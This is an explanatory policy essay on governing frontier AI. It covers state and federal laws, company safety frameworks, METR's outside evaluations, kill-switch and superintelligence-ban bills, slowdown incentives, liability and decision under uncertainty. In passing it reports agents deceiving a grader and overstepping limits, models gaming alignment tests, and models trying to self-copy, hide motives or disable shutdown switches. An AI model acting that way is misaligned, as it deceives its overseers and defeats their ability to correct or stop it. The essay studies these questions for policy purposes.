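California's law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The summer's break-ins were the worst AI incidents of the year, but they may not have triggered the law's reporting duty, because they injured nobody and the agents mostly tried to deceive a grader.

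Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei again defended this as necessary for flexibility. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for the Californian and European rules, and described its main framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A regulator can enforce the legal document, but following the more ambitious one is largely voluntary.

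New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Regulators have had four months to fine model providers in Europe, eleven months to enforce SB 53 in California and no time in New York, so there is little basis for judging how well any of these laws work.

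Congress has not passed a comparable law. The federal inquiries into OpenAI rely on general powers, and federal testing of new models relies largely on agreements with the companies. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes their future less certain.

China regulates AI services offered to the public more closely. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must meet content requirements, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 rules exempt research that is not offered to the public, and the American companies' worst failures occurred in that kind of research.

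### How the plans measure up

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies' published policies and practices. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or worse. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that is at least as capable as people. These grades predate the summer incidents and Anthropic's new policy, but they match what happened later. The leading companies had better plans than the others, but those plans had serious gaps.

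The early steps of a sound plan are the most complete. All three companies list hazards, describe how those hazards could lead to harm, and test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing estimates of the risk that remains after safeguards, and its reports cover models' tendencies as well as their abilities.

The biggest omission is a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The rating went from "very low" to "low" within a few months, and readers can't tell from the published reports which rating would have stopped a release. The manufacturer with the invoice agent could compare its estimate with a limit of one harmful payment in 20 years, whereas readers of these reports can only decide whether they trust Anthropic's judgement. Numbers would be hard to justify for catastrophes that have never happened, but even a rough range would make it easier to see whether the risk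 is rising.

Companies still make almost all of the decisions. California's law makes them publish more, but no state regulator has to approve a model before release. Companies are also mostly responsible for monitoring. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic (2026) still publishes an earlier account of the company's own breaches, which include tests that finished three days late and tests that lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The missing methods matter much more than the delay because they could make a model look weaker than it is.

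Outside checking has improved most. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from agents they used internally. METR (2026) classified misbehaving agents by how far they had knowingly overstepped their limits and how deceptive they had been. This is more useful than a pass-or-fail result, because an agent that openly ignores an instruction needs a different safeguard from one that hides its disobedience.

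The terms of this work have often favoured the companies. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to test the model itself. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic could also have blocked the October review altogether, though it removed nothing.

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Such access can be useful even before an outsider reaches any conclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found its fourth break-in only while collecting transcripts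 to give to METR.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs standard claims to check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. Until researchers have better methods, she wants companies to make more of the evidence public. Because of the redactions in the November assessment, other researchers cannot check whether METR's conclusions about Anthropic were right.

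## Which measures depend on which view is right

Better evidence may eventually settle some of these disputes, but the bills already before Congress range from mandatory incident reports to prison sentences for building superintelligence. Some proposals make sense whichever view of AI is right, while others would be wise on one view and harmful on another.

The table shows which measures someone who holds each view has reason to support. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

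| Measure | Neutral tool | Normal technology | Agent | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, limited permissions, outside investigation, stronger cyber defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wide access to open models | Usually | Yes | Divided | No |
| Restrictions on who may build the most capable models | Only to keep out criminals | No | Divided | Yes |
| Limits on autonomy | For important decisions | Case by case | Yes | Yes, but not enough alone |
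| Government power to order a shutdown | Seldom needed | In emergencies | Yes | Yes, while it still works |
| Coordinated slowdown | No | No, except perhaps for AI that builds AI | If controls fall behind | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | No | Divided | Often |

This simplifies a good deal, because people who share a view of AI may still disagree about how much to trust governments and how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

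### Common ground

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy "no regret" if it would help however AI develops. Their examples include early warning systems, defences against known risks, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and compulsory reporting of harmful events.

People can want the same measure for different reasons. Someone who sees AI as a neutral tool would read incident reports to learn how criminals use it, while someone who worries that optimisation itself creates risk would read them to check whether similarly trained models had learned to cheat in the same way. Limited permissions restrict what a thief can do with a stolen password and what an AI agent can do when it goes beyond its task.

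Despite agreement in principle, Congress has not yet passed a law. In late June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers incident reports, risk disclosure and outside audits. Much of the dispute is about who gets to make the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act's original text would stop states from adding substantive duties of their own in these areas. In November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep the more protective state laws, but no new text has followed.

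### Open models and nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences for developers or a ban on open models. The best argument for it is that one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each developer independently had a 1% chance a year of making a disastrous mistake, the yearly chance that at least one would do so is about 5% with five developers and about 39% with fifty. Governments could also watch five developers far more closely than fifty.

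Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nonproliferation is close to unenforceable. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building them. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain it.

They also argue that nonproliferation would create new dangers. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, one weakness exposes all of them, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only staff at the companies that make those models would have the access needed for serious safety research. And a society that relied on dangerous models staying locked up would be badly prepared if someone stole one.

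They prefer resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. To guard against biological attack, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether an attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a library. They would also encourage competition and open models, so that defenders have good AI too and safety doesn't depend on a single company or regulator. They admit that encouraging competition and open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend doing so cautiously while preparing to change course.

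Changing course is the weak part of this plan. A government can repeal a licensing law, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, and users can train away its safeguards. Resilience also takes time to build, and it helps little against a model that finds weaknesses in hospital software faster than hospitals can repair them.

The dispute is less polarised in practice than it sounds. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in support of open models in summer 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better models than America's, but Anthropic said it had never advocated banning open models. Amodei did call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of someone else's.

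### Limits on autonomy and the power to shut down

A limit on autonomy might require a person's approval before an agent spends money, or prohibit it from running unattended for more than an hour. The best argument for such a limit is that it caps the damage even if no one knows why the agent misbehaves. It helps equally whether the cause is a forged instruction, a misreading or a habit learned in training. The main objection is that people buy agents to avoid approving every step, so a company that obeys a strict limit may lose business to one that doesn't. A general limit would also burden many harmless uses.

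A narrower limit might attract more support. Narayanan would regulate fully closed loops of AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and is far more alarmed than Narayanan, told an interviewer in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. They would still have to agree on how much human involvement keeps a loop from counting as fully closed, since AI already does much of the programming at leading companies.

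Other legislators want to ensure that AI systems can be switched off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. A company would have 15 days to report an incident and could face penalties of $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

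The sponsors argue in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that no law now requires such an ability, and that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models. They present the bill as a response to that episode and to the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

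The bill's revenue threshold may leave another gap. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system only if it cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if its operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so it could escape the rule when people know least about it, unless regulators count it as a continuation of an older one.

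Semafor raises the more basic objection that a capable model may copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. It reports that researchers have already caught models trying all three. This doesn't justify going without a switch, but it is a good reason to test the switch on an uncooperative model. A developer's switch also can't shut down an open model running on somebody else's computer.

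In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If that fails, he will be better placed in January, when he joins the leadership of a Democratic House.

### A coordinated slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not demand an immediate pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his judgement that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer.

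The signers asked for help because each company has a reason not to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each get 2 points if both race and 3 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, even though they would each get 3 if both slowed down.

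An agreement with inspections could change the result. If inspectors catch a cheating company with probability *q* and the penalty is 3, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 3 when *q* is above one third. Inspections can therefore work without catching every cheat, but they require someone who can count chips or measure training runs in a rival's data centres, and a government willing to punish cheating.

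Company leaders have made similar arguments. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't require a company to do anything until others meet them.

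There are many reasons to doubt that anyone will bring about a slowdown. A writer for the newsletter Faster, Please! cites the poor record of social media regulation, political polarisation, competition with China and the Trump administration's inability to manage a large governance project. The writer also relays a warning that the public may hear "competitive pressure" as a refusal to stop making money. Even a slowdown that did happen could achieve little if companies kept buying chips throughout and then used them all at once. It would help only if people used the time for safety research or better controls.

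### A ban on superintelligence

In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also prohibit systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty".

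Sanders's best argument is that ignoring a real danger would be worse than guarding against a false one. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that in a Senate speech in early December he allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two supporters of the bill who build AI, a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

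The best objection to the bill is that it would ban far more than superintelligence. It also prohibits any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason points out that the first trait listed is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw products already on sale. Its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, did not endorse this bill and asked for "a more measured approach" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

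The bill has not passed. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. The bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and in September President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goals result, that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would be able to displace people and have a reason to do so, and that nobody would survive to learn from the first failure. If they are right, a national ban is too weak because the outcome would be the same whichever country built the system. They propose a treaty that would put concentrations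 of advanced chips under international monitoring, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. As a last resort, governments would destroy a data centre that defied the treaty.

If every step of that argument is right, almost any sacrifice is justified, but if any step fails, a halt could do far more harm than it prevents. The weakest step is the claim about goals. Training has produced models that cheat and overstep their instructions, but it has also greatly reduced such behaviour, and recent agents have often stopped when someone reminded them of the rules. Enforcing a halt would also be dangerous, because an attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that states already accept some risk of war to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and that a clear treaty would make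 force less likely.

### Who pays when nobody meant any harm

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is a practical test of the view that AI is only a tool. If every harm came from a malicious or careless user, courts could simply make the user pay. But suppose a careful accounting firm gives an agent a routine task, and the agent deletes a client's records because of a habit it learned in training. The records are lost even though the firm followed the instructions and the developer tested the model as thoroughly as its competitors do.

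Under negligence, the client has to show that the firm or the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. If both were careful, the client bears the loss. Under strict liability, whoever the law makes responsible pays even if they were careful. Many courts apply this rule to blasting with explosives, because blasting can injure neighbours however skilled the crew is.

Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 million of damage to other people, which averages $1,000 a year. Better isolation costs $400 a year and cuts the average damage to $200. Negligence and strict liability both encourage the company to buy it. Under negligence the company then owes nothing for the remaining $200, whereas under strict liability it pays that too. If the agent earns the company only $150 a year after the cost of isolation, the company will run it under negligence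 and stop under strict liability. Strict liability therefore affects how many agents a company runs. It also means a court doesn't have to work out which precautions were reasonable for a technology that its own developers barely understand.

Courts and legislatures still have to decide who is liable. Developers have less reason to fix how they train models if only users are liable, and users have less reason to limit the models' permissions if only developers are. The attack on Hugging Face is an easier case, because OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test, and its security staff had seen the message board in June. A negligence claim might well succeed there.

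The Knight First Amendment Institute essay considers liability better suited to AI than trying to establish every risk before release, but warns that the cause of a harm may be hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Strict liability solves neither problem. Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $50 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason for caution. Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers can cover, but they could not cover the catastrophes that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

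### A decision under uncertainty

Someone who can't tell which view is right can still compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose a restriction on advanced AI costs society 10 if AI is normal technology, through lost medicines and weaker competition, and averts a loss of 300 if it isn't. The units are arbitrary. If *p* is the probability that AI isn't normal technology, the restriction pays when

300*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

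which is true when *p* is above 10/310, or about 3.2%. A person who is 95% sure that Narayanan and Kapoor are right should therefore support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. One forecaster's 0.1% and another's 10% fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is just as hard to measure. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live could replace 300 with 3 million, and the restriction would then be justified at a probability of about 0.0003%.

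The usual reply is that legislators can't avoid the judgement by refusing to give a number, because a legislator who accepts these costs and votes against the restriction is acting as if *p* were below 3.2%. That is a fair point about consistency, but the legislator still doesn't know what *p* is. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that do little harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of restriction can answer that the people exposed to a catastrophe haven't agreed to the risk either.

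The other objection is that a restriction may create its own risks by concentrating power in a few companies or driving research into secret military projects.

| Assumption about the restriction | It pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Costs 10, averts 300 | 3.2% |
| Costs 10, averts only 150 | 6.3% |
| Costs 40 because it also entrenches a few companies, averts 300 | 11.8% |
| Costs 10, averts 300 a quarter of the time and otherwise adds a loss of 100 | Never |

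In the last row, the gains and losses from restriction cancel out if AI isn't normal technology, so there is no net benefit to offset the loss of 10. Defenders of restriction can reply that these figures depend on the specific measure. A rule against unsupervised AI research would affect a handful of companies, whereas a licence for every developer could entrench those companies for years.

Governments could also prepare now and restrict later, which is roughly what "Pacing the Frontier" calls for. Suppose preparing costs 1 in every case and averts 200 instead of 300 because governments would start restricting late. This approach is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.5%, and better than restricting at once if *p* is below about 8%. This assumes that a clear warning comes in time and that governments act on it. If both happened only half the time, restricting at once would become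 the better choice at about 4%.
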